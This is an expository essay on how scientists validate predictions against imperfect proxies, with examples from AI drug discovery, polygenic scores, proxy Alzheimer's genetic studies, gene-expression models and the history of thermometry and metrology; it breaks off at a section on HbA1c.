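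*A decision theoretic approach to model evaluation in computational drug discovery* (2018) examined random splitting on 25 public datasets and found that it misjudges how well models will do. The paper proposes splitting compounds by activity instead, to test, for instance, how well a model trained on weaker compounds predicts stronger ones. It also recommends scoring models by the consequences of their errors in drug discovery rather than by general measures of fit. That would distinguish Model A from Model B. But a model that passes such a test has still only predicted activity in an assay, because splitting the data differently doesn't add the missing data on patients.

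### Better keys for the wrong locks

Daphne Koller, an AI researcher who founded insitro, thinks the main obstacle to drug discovery is our ignorance of disease. According to insitro's *Introducing Deep Phenotype*, Koller's essay "Drug Discovery Has No Magic Wands" warns against building "better keys" for the "wrong locks". A molecule can bind perfectly to a protein that has little to do with the illness. Insitro sells an approach based on finding the right proteins, so it has an interest in this diagnosis, but good independent evidence supports much of it.

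Deep Phenotype cites a study of 640 new drugs that entered the large trials meant to support approval. Of these, 54 percent failed. Of the failures, 57 percent were due to lack of benefit and 17 percent to safety problems. A drug can fail to show benefit even when the biology behind it is right, because too little of it reached the diseased tissue or because the trial was badly designed. Nobody has reliable figures for how often each happens.

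Genetic evidence addresses the biology more directly. If people born with a variant of a gene are more or less likely to get a disease, the protein that gene encodes probably affects the disease in humans. Drugs aimed at proteins with such support have been about 2.6 times as likely to succeed in the clinic as others, and 3.7 times when the evidence comes from rare disorders caused by a single gene. Researchers have thus checked this proxy against success in patients across many drug programs, which has been done for few laboratory models. The comparison isn't randomised, though, and companies may run programs with genetic support differently.

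Animal models of Alzheimer's disease are much weaker proxies. Mice don't normally develop the protein deposits found in human patients, so researchers alter the mice's genes to produce them. The two most widely used kinds of mouse reproduce only about 30 percent of the protein changes seen in people with the disease, and mice with further alterations reproduce about 42 percent. These percentages don't measure predictive validity, because the missing changes might not affect how a particular drug works, but anyone relying on these mice needs a reason to think they don't.

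### Where proxies have worked

Nobody could test 800,000 compounds in patients, and even a poor proxy is far better than choosing at random. In the table above, a test with a correlation of only 0.3 raises the share of good candidates about 65-fold, from 0.001 percent to about 0.07 percent. Screening is therefore still worthwhile, and the argument for better proxies is about where to spend money.

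AI has also had great success in the nearby field of protein structure prediction. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, and its database holds more than 214 million predicted structures. Its developers could train and test it on structures that scientists had determined by experiment over decades, which are very close to the target. Protein folding is also much the same across species. Proteins that share only 20 to 25 percent of their sequence routinely fold into the same shape, so data from bacteria can help with human proteins, whereas data on Alzheimer's disease in mice carry over to people much less well.

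Researchers are also testing more AI designs experimentally. Drug Target Review describes a group of papers from early 2026 in which AI-designed molecules worked in preclinical tests, including a short peptide that kills *Staphylococcus* bacteria. These results are better evidence than a high score on held-out data, because the molecules were new and researchers had made and tested them, which is one stage closer to testing them in patients.

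### AI-designed drugs in human trials

Clinical results so far fit the idea that AI has improved the molecules more than the choice of biological targets. *AI can now design drugs in seconds*, a blog post, puts the phase I success rate of AI-discovered drugs at 80 to 90 percent, compared with 40 to 65 percent for other drugs. In phase II, which starts to test whether a drug benefits patients, both groups succeed about 40 percent of the time. Few AI-discovered drugs have finished phase II, so that comparison is rough. If both AI success rates held up, the share of drugs that get from phase I to approval might rise from 5–10 percent to 9–18 percent, a large gain for an industry that spends most of its money on drugs that fail.

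Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein and design the molecule for one of the best-known candidates, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. In a phase IIa trial, patients' lung capacity improved over 12 weeks, with larger improvements at higher doses. This is encouraging evidence about both the choice of protein and the molecule, although lung capacity over 12 weeks is itself a surrogate for living longer.

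Scientific Computing World's *Why AI drug revolution hasn't delivered* reports that no AI-discovered drug has completed its trials and reached patients. Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib may soon change that, depending on what counts as AI. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it using Schrödinger's software, which relies heavily on physics simulations of how molecules bind. According to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026), the FDA has accepted it for priority review based on phase III results from nearly 3,000 people. A decision is expected in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

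*Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) reports that zasocitinib also beat a rival pill, Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu, in a phase III trial that compared them directly. The main evidence for the drug is how well it clears the skin, which is close to what people with psoriasis want from a treatment, so the proxy and the target can differ only a little. But both pills block the same protein, TYK2, and Sotyktu's success had already shown that blocking it helps. In Koller's terms, Nimbus made a better key for a lock that turned out to be the right one. The trial is strong evidence that computation can help chemists improve a molecule, but much weaker evidence that it can help them choose which protein to aim at.

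## Genomic prediction: scores checked against imperfect phenotypes

Genetic evidence has a good record of helping drug companies choose the right proteins to target. Geneticists also use DNA to predict the traits of individual animals, plants and people, but they check these predictions against measurements that only partly reflect what they want to know.

An individual's *genotype* is the set of DNA variants it carries. A *phenotype* is a measured trait, such as a cow's milk yield or a person's years of schooling. *Heritability*, written h², is the share of a phenotype's variance in a given population that comes from genetic differences. An animal's *breeding value* is the sum of its genes' additive effects on a trait. On average, the animal passes on half of this value to its offspring.

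A *polygenic score* applies much the same idea to people. Researchers run a *genome-wide association study*, which tests variants across the genome, usually one at a time, for association with a trait. To score someone, they multiply the number of copies the person has of each variant by that variant's estimated effect and add the results.

### Breeding values

A dairy farmer choosing a bull wants to know its breeding value for milk yield. Bulls give no milk, and even a cow's yield depends on her feed and health as well as her genes. The phenotype is therefore p = g + e, where g is the breeding value and e is everything else. Breeders train a model on some animals, use it to predict the breeding values of others, and correlate these predictions, ĝ, with those animals' phenotypes. This correlation, r(ĝ,p), is the model's *predictive ability*. Its *accuracy* is r(ĝ,g), the correlation between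 the predictions and the true breeding values.

*Influence of Outliers on Accuracy Estimation in Genomic Prediction in Plant Breeding* derives the usual link between the two:

r(ĝ,g) = r(ĝ,p) / h

The square root of heritability, h, is also the correlation between g and p, so dividing predictive ability by h is the correction for attenuation again. With a predictive ability of 0.40 and a heritability of 0.25, h is 0.5 and accuracy is 0.40/0.5 = 0.80.

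The accuracy depends on the heritability estimate. *Strategies to improve the accuracy and reduce costs of genomic prediction* reports an accuracy of 0.615 in Atlantic salmon for a heritability of 0.25, which implies a predictive ability of about 0.31. The heritability had a standard error of 0.06, and values within one standard error of the estimate give accuracies from 0.55 to 0.71. A method that used only pedigrees had an accuracy of 0.51 and would have ranked second whatever the heritability.

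The correction can give an accuracy above 1, which is impossible. For example, underestimating the heritability as 0.10 would turn a predictive ability of 0.40 into an accuracy of 1.26. *Genomic dissection and prediction of heading date in perennial ryegrass* acknowledges that such estimates can fall outside the possible range. Plant breeders can reduce the correction by growing each family in several plots and averaging the measurements. With a heritability of 0.25 for one plot, the average of nine plots has a heritability of 0.75, so h rises from 0.5 to 0.87.

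Researchers also use the word "accuracy" inconsistently. *Assessing Predictive Properties of Genome-Wide Selection in Soybeans* divides the correlation by h before calling the result accuracy, whereas *A Comparative Study of Optimizing Genomic Prediction Accuracy in Commercial Pigs* uses the word for the uncorrected correlation. The same predictions could therefore have an accuracy of 0.80 in one paper and 0.40 in another.

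### When relatives share a farm

The correction assumes that the predictions are unrelated to e. Without that assumption,

r(ĝ,p) = h × r(ĝ,g) + √(1−h²) × r(ĝ,e)

Suppose each bull's daughters live mostly on one farm, and some farms have better feed. A model trained on some of the daughters will attribute part of the feed's effect to their father's genes. If breeders test the model on other daughters from the same farms, its predictions will look accurate partly because those cows ate the same feed. A farmer elsewhere who bought semen from a bull whose daughters had better feed would get cows that perform worse than predicted.

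Dividing by h magnifies this error. The table shows the true accuracy when the formula gives 0.80 and the predictions correlate at only 0.15 with the environment.

| Heritability | Factor that multiplies r(ĝ,e) | Accuracy from the formula | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 0.10 | 3.0 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

The correction is therefore least trustworthy for traits with low heritability, where it makes the biggest difference. There is some evidence of the problem in people. *Efficient polygenic risk scores for biobank scale data* used relatives' phenotypes to improve predictions and found that the gap between measured and theoretical accuracy grew in proportion to relatedness. It attributed the gap to family environment.

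Breeders can reduce the problem by keeping relatives together when they split the data. *Integrative Genomic Analyses Identify and Prioritize Candidate Loci for Metatarsal Length*, a study of 330 broiler chickens, kept all the offspring of each father in the same fold, so no test bird had a paternal half-sibling in the training data. *Breeding for adaptation to climate change*, a study of white spruce, spread every family across all the folds. But if a breeder will use the model on new members of known families, excluding their relatives from the training data removes genuine information about their genes. The spruce design would mislead mainly if families also shared growing conditions, which foresters can prevent by planting each family at random across the site.

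The chicken researchers estimated heritability from all 330 birds, including those they tested on, so the estimate isn't independent of the test even when the birds are split by family. They caution against treating the adjusted figure as a fully independent measure of accuracy.

### Comparing siblings

In human studies, family members also share environments, and researchers can't assign children to homes at random. A polygenic score for education may predict schooling partly because parents with certain variants provide a different upbringing, whether or not the child inherits those variants. It may also reflect ancestry, if groups with different variants also have different schools. Or it may reflect people's tendency to choose partners like themselves, which makes variants for different traits occur together.

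Comparing siblings removes most of this. Siblings have the same parents and ancestry, and chance determines which of a parent's two copies of a gene each child gets. As *Annual Research Review* explains, if a score predicts differences between siblings less well than differences in the population, the drop indicates how much these other influences contributed.

*Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* made this comparison in non-identical twins. Where a score significantly predicted differences between families, its association within families was 44 percent weaker on average. The drop was 48 percent for IQ and 49 percent for grades in GCSEs, the exams English students take at about 16. For height, the drop was 12 percent and not statistically significant.

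*Sibling validation of polygenic risk scores and complex trait prediction* instead correlated the difference in score between two people with the difference in their traits, for about 21,000 pairs of siblings and for random pairs. Even a score that captured only the effects of a person's own DNA would do somewhat worse between siblings, because they differ less genetically than random pairs do. If the trait has a correlation of 0.25 between siblings, and parents are no more alike than random couples, the correlation between score and trait differences should fall to about 82 percent of its value in random pairs. The last column of the table applies this calculation.

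| Trait | Random pairs | Siblings | Expected for siblings if only their own DNA mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.345 | 0.271 | 0.28 |
| Body fat percentage | 0.319 | 0.245 | 0.26 |
| Educational attainment | 0.256 | 0.089 | 0.21 |

Because siblings are more alike, we'd expect nearly all of the drop for body mass index and body fat, but less than half of the drop for education. The real resemblance between siblings in schooling is probably stronger than 0.25, which would raise the expected figure and make the shortfall larger.

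If the goal is only to forecast how long a child will stay in school, the population correlation of 0.256 is the right one to report, because family background helps the forecast. A researcher who wants to know the effect of the child's own variants needs the sibling result.

### Other ancestries

Most large genetic studies have recruited mainly people of European ancestry. Scores built from them usually predict less well in other groups, often worst in people of African ancestry. One reason is that association studies often identify a variant that sits near the causal one and tends to be inherited with it. Suppose this marker has a correlation of 0.9 with the causal variant in Europeans and 0.3 in another population. If the causal variant has the same effect in both, the marker's correlation with the trait will be a third as strong in the second population. Another reason is that some causal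 variants are rare or absent among the people in the original study, so the score leaves them out.

Rastogi, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measured a similar loss when predicting gene expression, which is how much RNA a person's cells make from a gene. In *Fine-tuning sequence-to-expression models on personal genome and transcriptome data*, they trained models on people's DNA and expression data. When they tested on randomly chosen new people, the average correlation between predicted and measured expression was 0.28. For a separate random set of genes, they trained only on people of European ancestry and tested on Yoruba people from Nigeria, and the correlation was 0.17. Results were only slightly worse for genes with more variants unseen in training, so they mainly blame the models' failure to identify the causal variants.

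In *xDecoder unlocks the potential of genomic foundation models*, Li, Luo and Huang (2026) also found weaker results in Yoruba people, using the same genes and trained model for both groups. Genes with a larger gap between the groups tended to have more variants found in only one population and greater differences in how neighbouring variants were inherited together. No single factor explained the gap.

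A score's correlation with a phenotype can be lower in one population even if the score tracks genes equally well there. Heritability may be lower, for example, in a country where people have more varied diets. If heritability fell from 0.50 to 0.25, a score that predicted the genetic part of a trait just as accurately would lose 29 percent of its correlation with the phenotype. Researchers who compare populations by raw correlations can't distinguish this effect of heritability from a failure to identify the right variants.

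### Scores for embryos

Several companies sell polygenic scores to people choosing among IVF embryos. Nobody can check a score against the embryo's own outcome when the choice is made, because outcomes such as schooling and heart disease come years later. A company can instead show that the score predicts the trait in adults, but much of the dispute is over which adults it should be tested on.

Embryos from the same couple are siblings, so the relevant evidence is how well a score distinguishes siblings. If parents choose the highest-scoring of five embryos, its score will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, assuming scores are normally distributed. Multiplying by the correlation between score and education among siblings, 0.089, gives an expected gain of 0.10 standard deviations of education among siblings. Using the correlation from random pairs, 0.256, would predict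 a gain of 0.30. If a standard deviation among siblings is about three years of schooling, the sibling correlation predicts a gain of about four months, and the correlation from random pairs predicts about eleven.

Sellers can fairly reply that for some traits, such as body mass index, the sibling result is close to that expected from genes alone, and that scores improve as studies grow. A sibling test addresses the objection about family background, but it addresses the one about ancestry only if the siblings resemble the customers. The siblings in these tests also grew up decades ago, and a variant that affected schooling or weight then may have a smaller or larger effect on a child born now. Parents who want to avoid a disease have a further problem, because a score may predict a stand-in for the disease instead of the disease itself.

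### A parent's illness in place of a diagnosis

Alzheimer's disease usually appears late in life, so most volunteers in a large biobank don't have it yet. Geneticists often ask whether a volunteer's parents had dementia and count those who say yes as *proxy cases*. They call this a genome-wide association study by proxy, or GWAX. Because a child inherits half of each parent's DNA, a variant's association with proxy status is about half as strong as its association with the disease itself. Researchers need roughly four times as many people to detect it, but biobanks are large enough to supply them.

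*Genomics and Functional Genomics of Alzheimer's Disease* reports that the first such study, in 2017, had 14,482 proxy cases. On its own, it identified only *APOE*, a gene already known to have a large effect on Alzheimer's risk. Combined with data on diagnosed patients, it also identified four new regions of the genome. Proxy cases soon became a large part of the field. In one recent study, they made up 49,275 of 111,326 cases, according to *Downward bias in the association between APOE and Alzheimer's Disease*.

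*GWAS on family history of Alzheimer's disease* found a genetic correlation close to 1 between parental history and the results of an earlier study of Alzheimer's patients, meaning that variants tended to have similar effects on both. This seemed to support using parental history as a proxy for the disease. But many of the patients in the earlier study had no biomarker or autopsy confirmation, so the comparison was partly between two imperfect measures.

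*Pervasive biases in proxy genome-wide association studies based on parental history* (*Nature Genetics*, 2024) identifies two problems that researchers had not corrected. Parents have to live long enough to develop Alzheimer's, so variants that protect against heart disease or cancer can appear to cause dementia. The people who answer questions about their parents' health are also not a random sample. The paper shows that these biases lead to highly misleading genetic correlations between Alzheimer's and education.

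*Mendelian randomization highlights significant difference and genetic heterogeneity* shows how misleading the proxy can be. It used 162 genetic variants associated with schooling to estimate schooling's effect on Alzheimer's through Mendelian randomization, which treats the chance inheritance of variants as a natural experiment. In data on diagnosed patients, an extra 3.6 years of schooling cut the odds of Alzheimer's by 29 percent. In proxy data, the same schooling raised them by 84 percent. The p-value was about 0.0001 for the diagnosed data and below 0.000000000000001 for the proxy data. Both proxy datasets had more than 300,000 people, compared with about 64,000 for the diagnosed cases, so their size made the doubtful result look more certain.

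*Disentangling the Causal Effects of Education and Participation Bias on Alzheimer Disease* (2025) found the same reversal when a dataset included proxy cases, and suggests that survival and reporting biases are the likely cause. *Genetic Associations Between Modifiable Risk Factors and Alzheimer Disease* (2023) offers another explanation. A volunteer's education reflects their parents' education, which may affect whether the parents get a diagnosis and whether the volunteer knows about it.

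A genetic correlation near 1 doesn't rule out such a reversal. Suppose diagnosed Alzheimer's has a genetic correlation of 0.95 with the proxy and −0.2 with education. By the earlier formula, the genetic correlation between education and the proxy could be anything from −0.50 to +0.12.

### Do larger samples compensate?

The defence of proxy cases is strongest when the aim is to discover variants. One response to the 2024 paper, posted on Alzforum, a website for Alzheimer's researchers, is that proxy cases greatly increase statistical power. According to this response, proxy studies do tend to underestimate effects, but the variants that pass the strict threshold for discovery have similar effects with and without proxy cases. This is compatible with the evidence on education. A small bias hardly matters for a variant with a large effect, but a genetic correlation combines many thousands of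 tiny effects, and the same small bias in each can dominate the total.

*Consensus meta-analysis of genome-wide association studies for Alzheimer's disease and related dementias* (2026), the largest analysis so far, combined 128,681 cases and proxy cases with 849,833 controls. It identified 91 genomic regions associated with Alzheimer's or related dementias and detected 56 of them specifically in clinically diagnosed Alzheimer's cases. The other 35 could still be real associations. Some may affect other dementias, which relatives can easily confuse with Alzheimer's, and others may need more diagnosed cases to detect.

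*Mendelian randomization identifies proteins involved in neurodegenerative diseases*, a study of blood proteins, had the same difficulty. It found 78 proteins linked to Alzheimer's in data that included proxy cases. Only 23 of those links held up in an older dataset without proxy cases, all in the same direction. The older dataset was also smaller, so the analysis of it might have missed real links.

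Whether proxy cases resemble diagnosed ones may depend on the population. *Identification of 16 novel Alzheimer’s disease susceptibility loci* defends the use of proxy cases for their statistical power, but its results suggest that proxy cases correlate well with definite Alzheimer's only in more homogeneous biobanks, such as the UK's, and perhaps only in people of European ancestry.

When biobank records are incomplete, researchers can also use machine learning to predict who has a disease, then run the genetic study on the predictions in place of diagnoses. The University of Wisconsin–Madison reports that Lu, who also worked on the 2024 Alzheimer's paper, and colleagues found that this can falsely link variants to type 2 diabetes. For instance, if a model predicts diabetes partly from body weight, a variant that affects only weight may appear to affect diabetes.

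### Predicting gene expression across genes and across people

Scores built from association studies depend on variants already seen in many people. A model that could predict a variant's effect from the surrounding DNA would also help with rare and new variants. Since about 2018, researchers have trained neural networks to predict gene expression from DNA sequence. Most learn from the *reference genome*, a standard human sequence, paired with measurements from many cell types.

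Developers usually test these models across genes, checking whether they predict that gene A is more active than gene B. A doctor interpreting a patient's genome needs to know whether gene A is more active in this patient than in other people, and why. In 2023, two teams tested the same models both across genes and across people.

Huang, Shuai and colleagues (2023), in *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models*, tested four models on the DNA around each of 3,259 genes in 421 people. For Enformer, one of the strongest, the correlation between predicted and measured expression across genes within one person averaged 0.55. The correlations across people for a single gene centred near zero for all four models, even though earlier work had linked each gene to a nearby variant that predicts its expression. Simple linear models, trained separately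 for each gene on people's variants and expression, predicted the differences between people much better.

Sasse, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression from DNA*, tested Enformer on brain tissue from 839 people. Across 6,825 genes, the correlation between predicted and observed expression across people averaged 0.01, though it was as high as 0.85 for some genes, such as *DDX11*. Of the 598 genes where predictions were significantly related to expression, 195 had a negative correlation, meaning the model tended to predict higher expression in people who had lower expression. It often identified variants that mattered but got the direction of their effect wrong. Huang and colleagues likewise found that the four models agreed more on how strongly their predictions related to a gene's expression than on the direction of that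 relationship.

Zhang, Tasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Disease relevance and replicability of deep learning gene expression prediction*, report that high scores across genes come largely from predicting which genes are switched on at all in a tissue. Suppose half of all genes have an expression of 0, and the rest average 4 with a standard deviation of 1. A model that predicts only which genes are on would have a correlation of 0.94 across all genes but no correlation among the active ones. It would also be useless for telling people apart, since any two people have nearly the same genes switched on in a given tissue.

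### What newer models can do

Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome processes a million letters of DNA at a time. It predicts the direction of a variant's effect better than the previous best model, with an AUC of 0.80 compared with 0.75 (*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, *Nature*, January 2026). At a confidence threshold where 90 percent of predicted directions are correct, AlphaGenome covers 41 percent of the known variants in the test, and the older model covers 19 percent. The developers had not tested it on personal genomes, where they say such models are known to be weak.

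Shen (2025), in *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*, had already tested AlphaGenome's predictions of how gene expression differs between people, using data from 953 people for 300 genes in various tissues. The predictions correlated positively with expression across people in 72 percent of the combinations of gene and tissue, compared with 45 percent for Enformer. Guessing would give about 50 percent, so this is a real improvement. For one gene, *CUTALP*, the correlation in lung tissue went from −0.81 with Enformer to +0.82 with AlphaGenome. Simpler models trained on people's own data still did better overall.

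Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. AlphaGenome was the best of the models they tested without training on personal data, but its correlations across people were modest. Its predictions were significant for 64 of 200 genes, by a lenient test that about 20 would pass by chance. The best model they trained on personal data had significant predictions for 99.

Training on personal genomes improves predictions for the genes used in training. Rastogi and colleagues raised Enformer's average correlation across new people from 0.06 to 0.28. Much of the variation in expression isn't genetic, so even a perfect model would fall well short of 1, just as predictive ability in cattle can't normally exceed h. But for genes left out of the extra training, the models did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse. *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal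 genomes* found the same pattern in blood samples. In November 2026, *BEND 2.0* reported that personal DNA improved the predictions of simple linear models for genes they had trained on, but gave almost no gain in regions they hadn't.

The failure on new genes matters because linear models can already handle familiar ones. The main reason to use a DNA sequence model is to interpret variants that nobody has studied, and a new gene is a good test of that. A test on new people with familiar genes mostly shows whether the model has learned which known variants predict expression, which the model can do without learning how DNA controls genes.

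More data of the same kind hasn't solved the problem. Li and colleagues increased the number of people in training from 50 to 250, but predictions for new genes remained nearly useless. When Spiro, Tu and colleagues (2026) added more genes in *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes*, performance on the original genes fell. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026) points out that natural human variation covers only a tiny fraction of possible DNA sequences, so it reveals little about general rules.

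Li and colleagues improved predictions for new genes by measuring how open each person's DNA was, which affects whether cells can read a gene. Including this measurement raised the average correlation across people from about zero to 0.13. But summing the openness measurements around each gene, without using the DNA sequence, gave 0.14. The improvement came from measuring something closer to expression in the same person, which the model still couldn't infer from DNA.

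Spiro and colleagues had more success with DNA methylation, chemical marks on DNA that help control genes. Training a model on personal data from up to 100,000 regions of the genome improved its predictions of differences between people in regions it had never seen. Methylation involves fewer steps between DNA and measurement than gene expression does, which may make its rules easier to learn.

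## How measurement science validates quantities it can reach only indirectly

Drug companies, radiologists and geneticists all check their methods against something other than what they want to know, and so does anyone who uses a thermometer. A thermometer shows the height of a column of liquid, and people infer the temperature from it. The argument that success with a correlate never establishes success with the target seems to rule out trusting thermometers as well as risk scores, so it probably contains a mistake.

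The objection is right that measurement is indirect. Validating a measurement requires separate evidence about how the target relates to the instrument's readings, but it doesn't require direct access to the target. Physicists spent more than a century collecting that evidence for temperature.

### Checking a thermometer without knowing the temperature

Suppose we fill one thermometer with mercury, one with alcohol and one with water. We mark 0 where each stands in melting ice and 100 where it stands in boiling water, and divide the space between into equal degrees. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26. To find out which is right, we would need to know the actual temperature, which would require a thermometer we already trusted.

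The philosopher Hasok Chang called this the *problem of nomic measurement* in a 2004 book on the history of thermometry ("nomic" means having to do with laws). NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, lays it out in four steps:

1. We want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. We can't observe X, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y, such as the height of a liquid.
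3. The inference needs a law that gives X as a function of Y.
4. To test that law, we would have to know the values of both X and Y.

In 1772, the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc tried to test thermometers by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. The mixture's temperature should be exactly halfway between the two, or 40 on De Luc's scale, which ran from 0 at freezing to 80 at boiling. A mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2. De Luc concluded that mercury was the right liquid for thermometers.

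But the calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler, and nobody could settle the question without a thermometer.

In the 1840s, the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers for *comparability*, meaning that thermometers of the same type agree with each other even when details of their construction differ. The test needs almost no theory of heat, only the assumption that an object can't have two temperatures at once. If two thermometers disagree, at least one is wrong. Mercury thermometers failed the test at high temperatures because their readings depended on the kind of glass.

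| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 °C | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 200 °C | 201.3 | 199.7 |
| 300 °C | 305.7 | 301.1 |
| 350 °C | 360.5 | 354.0 |

Air thermometers did much better. When Regnault filled them with air at different densities, their readings stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to 340 °C.

This was a good reason to reject mercury at high temperatures, but it didn't prove that air was right. According to NYU's notes on a later chapter, Regnault had not established that air expands in proportion to temperature. If air expanded unevenly, all air thermometers would share the error and still agree. In the terms used at the start, Regnault had shown that air thermometers were reliable. A thermometer filled with a different gas disagreed with an air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at around 320 °C.

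### Improvement without a foundation

Chang explains how physicists made progress anyway through *epistemic iteration*. People start with an imperfect standard because they have nothing better, use it to build an improved one, and then use the improved one to correct the first. Even Regnault's air thermometer contained a mercury thermometer, which measured the temperature of the small amount of air in some thin connecting tubes. If those tubes held 1 percent of the air, an error of 3 degrees there would shift the result by less than a tenth of a degree. Regnault could therefore use mercury for this small correction while showing that it was unfit for the main measurement.

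Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* retells Chang's example of the freezing point of mercury, which a mercury thermometer can't measure well. Henry Cavendish assumed that mercury kept contracting regularly until it froze. Claude Pouillet later compared an air thermometer, several alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, in which a junction of two metals produces a voltage that depends on temperature. All of them gave about −40 °C. Nobody had proved any of them accurate at such temperatures, but instruments that rely on expanding gas, contracting alcohol and a voltage are unlikely to be wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

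William Thomson, who became Lord Kelvin, later supplied the theoretical link by defining temperature through the theory of heat engines instead of the behaviour of any one substance. His experiments with Joule then helped connect this definition to real gas thermometers. Physicists now had a reason, independent of the agreement among air thermometers, to think those thermometers came close to measuring temperature.

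### Error, or a different quantity?

Agreement among instruments is not enough without a theory of what their readings depend on. If two thermometers hang in a breeze and one has its bulb wrapped in wet cloth, the bare one might read 25 °C and the wrapped one 18 °C. Both work correctly, but evaporation cools the wrapped bulb, so that thermometer measures wet-bulb temperature, which depends on humidity as well as air temperature. Someone who didn't know about evaporation could reasonably call it inaccurate. A hundred wrapped thermometers in the same breeze would all agree without giving the air temperature.

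When two procedures give different results, either at least one is inaccurate or they measure different quantities. The philosopher Eran Tal calls deciding between these explanations the problem of *quantity individuation*. He argues that we can't tell from the results which explanation is right, because we can always attribute a disagreement to a systematic error that we haven't found.

We could instead say that every procedure measures its own quantity, as the physicist Percy Bridgman nearly did in 1927. As Tal (2013) recounts in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, Bridgman held that rulers and timed electromagnetic pulses strictly speaking measure two quantities, "length-1" and "length-2", though people may use one name while the results agree. One problem with this view is that it makes every procedure automatically reliable, since a ruler's reading would always be correct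 for the quantity that rulers measure.

The doctoral thesis *The Epistemology of Measurement* (Tal, 2012) argues that whether we treat a gap between two readings as an error or as a sign of a second quantity depends on how scientists model their instruments. If the theory of evaporation predicts a gap of 7 degrees at today's humidity, we can correct the wrapped thermometer's reading to get the air temperature. If no model explains the gap, we can't yet tell whether it is an error or reflects a second quantity.

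The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes two requirements in accounts of this kind. The results must be consistent across different instruments and environments, which guards against quirks of one instrument. The assumptions behind the results must also fit what people know about the quantity, which guards against measuring the wrong thing. The wrapped thermometers give consistent results, but treating those results as air temperatures fails the second requirement.

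Even both together are no guarantee. Jalloh objects to basing calibration on coherence because a whole set of instruments and assumptions can be wrong together (systemic error). The best protection is probably to use different kinds of instrument, as Pouillet did with his three kinds of thermometer.

### How metrologists do it

Metrology, the science of measurement, has turned these lessons into a routine. The first step is to specify the *measurand*, the quantity to be measured. Its definition can describe conditions that no laboratory can produce. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) uses the second, the unit of time, as an example. A second is exactly 9,192,631,770 periods of a certain radiation from an undisturbed caesium atom. Real atoms collide with each other and absorb heat from the walls of the apparatus, so no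 atomic clock satisfies the definition.

The next step is to model the instrument and everything that disturbs it. Collisions between atoms shift an atomic clock's frequency, and physicists can't remove every atom, because then there would be no signal. They run the clock at several densities and use the results to estimate its frequency at zero density. Suppose that halving the density lowers the frequency by 3 parts in a million billion. If the shift is proportional to density in theory, the remaining half must be adding another 3 parts, which the physicists subtract. This gives them evidence about how far their measurements are from the undisturbed frequency, even though they have never observed it.

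Metrologists then calibrate other instruments through a documented chain of comparisons, each with a stated uncertainty. A result with such a chain behind it is *traceable*. For example, the maker of a kitchen scale adjusts it with metal weights that a laboratory has compared with more accurate ones, and the comparisons continue up to an experiment that realises the definition of the kilogram.

Metrologists judge a cheaper clock against the definition of the second by comparing it with the atomic clock at the top of its calibration chain and including the atomic clock's estimated bias and uncertainty in the assessment. If they judged the cheaper clock only by how closely it matched the atomic clock, it would inherit the atomic clock's errors.

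Developers of predictive models often stop validating once the predictions match the test data. *Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine learning systems in materials science* (Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and Jablonka, 2025) gives the example of band gaps, which help determine how well a material conducts electricity. A common method of calculating band gaps systematically underestimates them. A model trained on the calculated values learns to underestimate them too, so it scores well when tested against other calculated values but is wrong about real materials.

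The last step is to state the uncertainty. Metrologists estimate some components of it from the statistics of repeated readings and others from sources such as a calibration certificate or a physical theory, according to the official vocabulary of metrology (JCGM, 2012). They express both kinds as variances and combine them. If a reference weight is uncertain by 0.3 grams and the comparison with it by an independent 0.4 grams, the result is uncertain by √(0.3² + 0.4²), or 0.5 grams. Repeating the comparison many times would reduce the random part of the 0.4 grams but would not change the 0.3 grams from the reference weight.

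Some uncertainty remains even with perfect instruments, because no definition is complete. Sound travels through air at about 331 metres per second at 0 °C and 343 at 20 °C, so even a flawless experiment can't give a single value for "the speed of sound in air" if the temperature isn't specified. The JCGM calls the uncertainty that comes from an incomplete definition *definitional uncertainty* and describes it as the practical minimum for any measurement of a given measurand. Specifying the temperature reduces it, but humidity also has a small effect, and a definition can always include more detail.

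The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) reports in *Webinar explores future definition of ‘measurement uncertainty’* (2025) that a committee has proposed redefining uncertainty as "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement." The current definition refers to the dispersion of values attributed to the measurand, which a reader could easily mistake for the scatter of repeated readings. The change isn't final, and iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC DGuide 99* still lists the new edition as a draft.

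### A blood test for diabetes

HbA1c is haemoglobin with glucose attached. Red blood cells live for about four months, so the share of haemoglobin in this form reflects a patient's average blood glucose over the past two or three months. Doctors use this measure to diagnose diabetes and adjust treatment.

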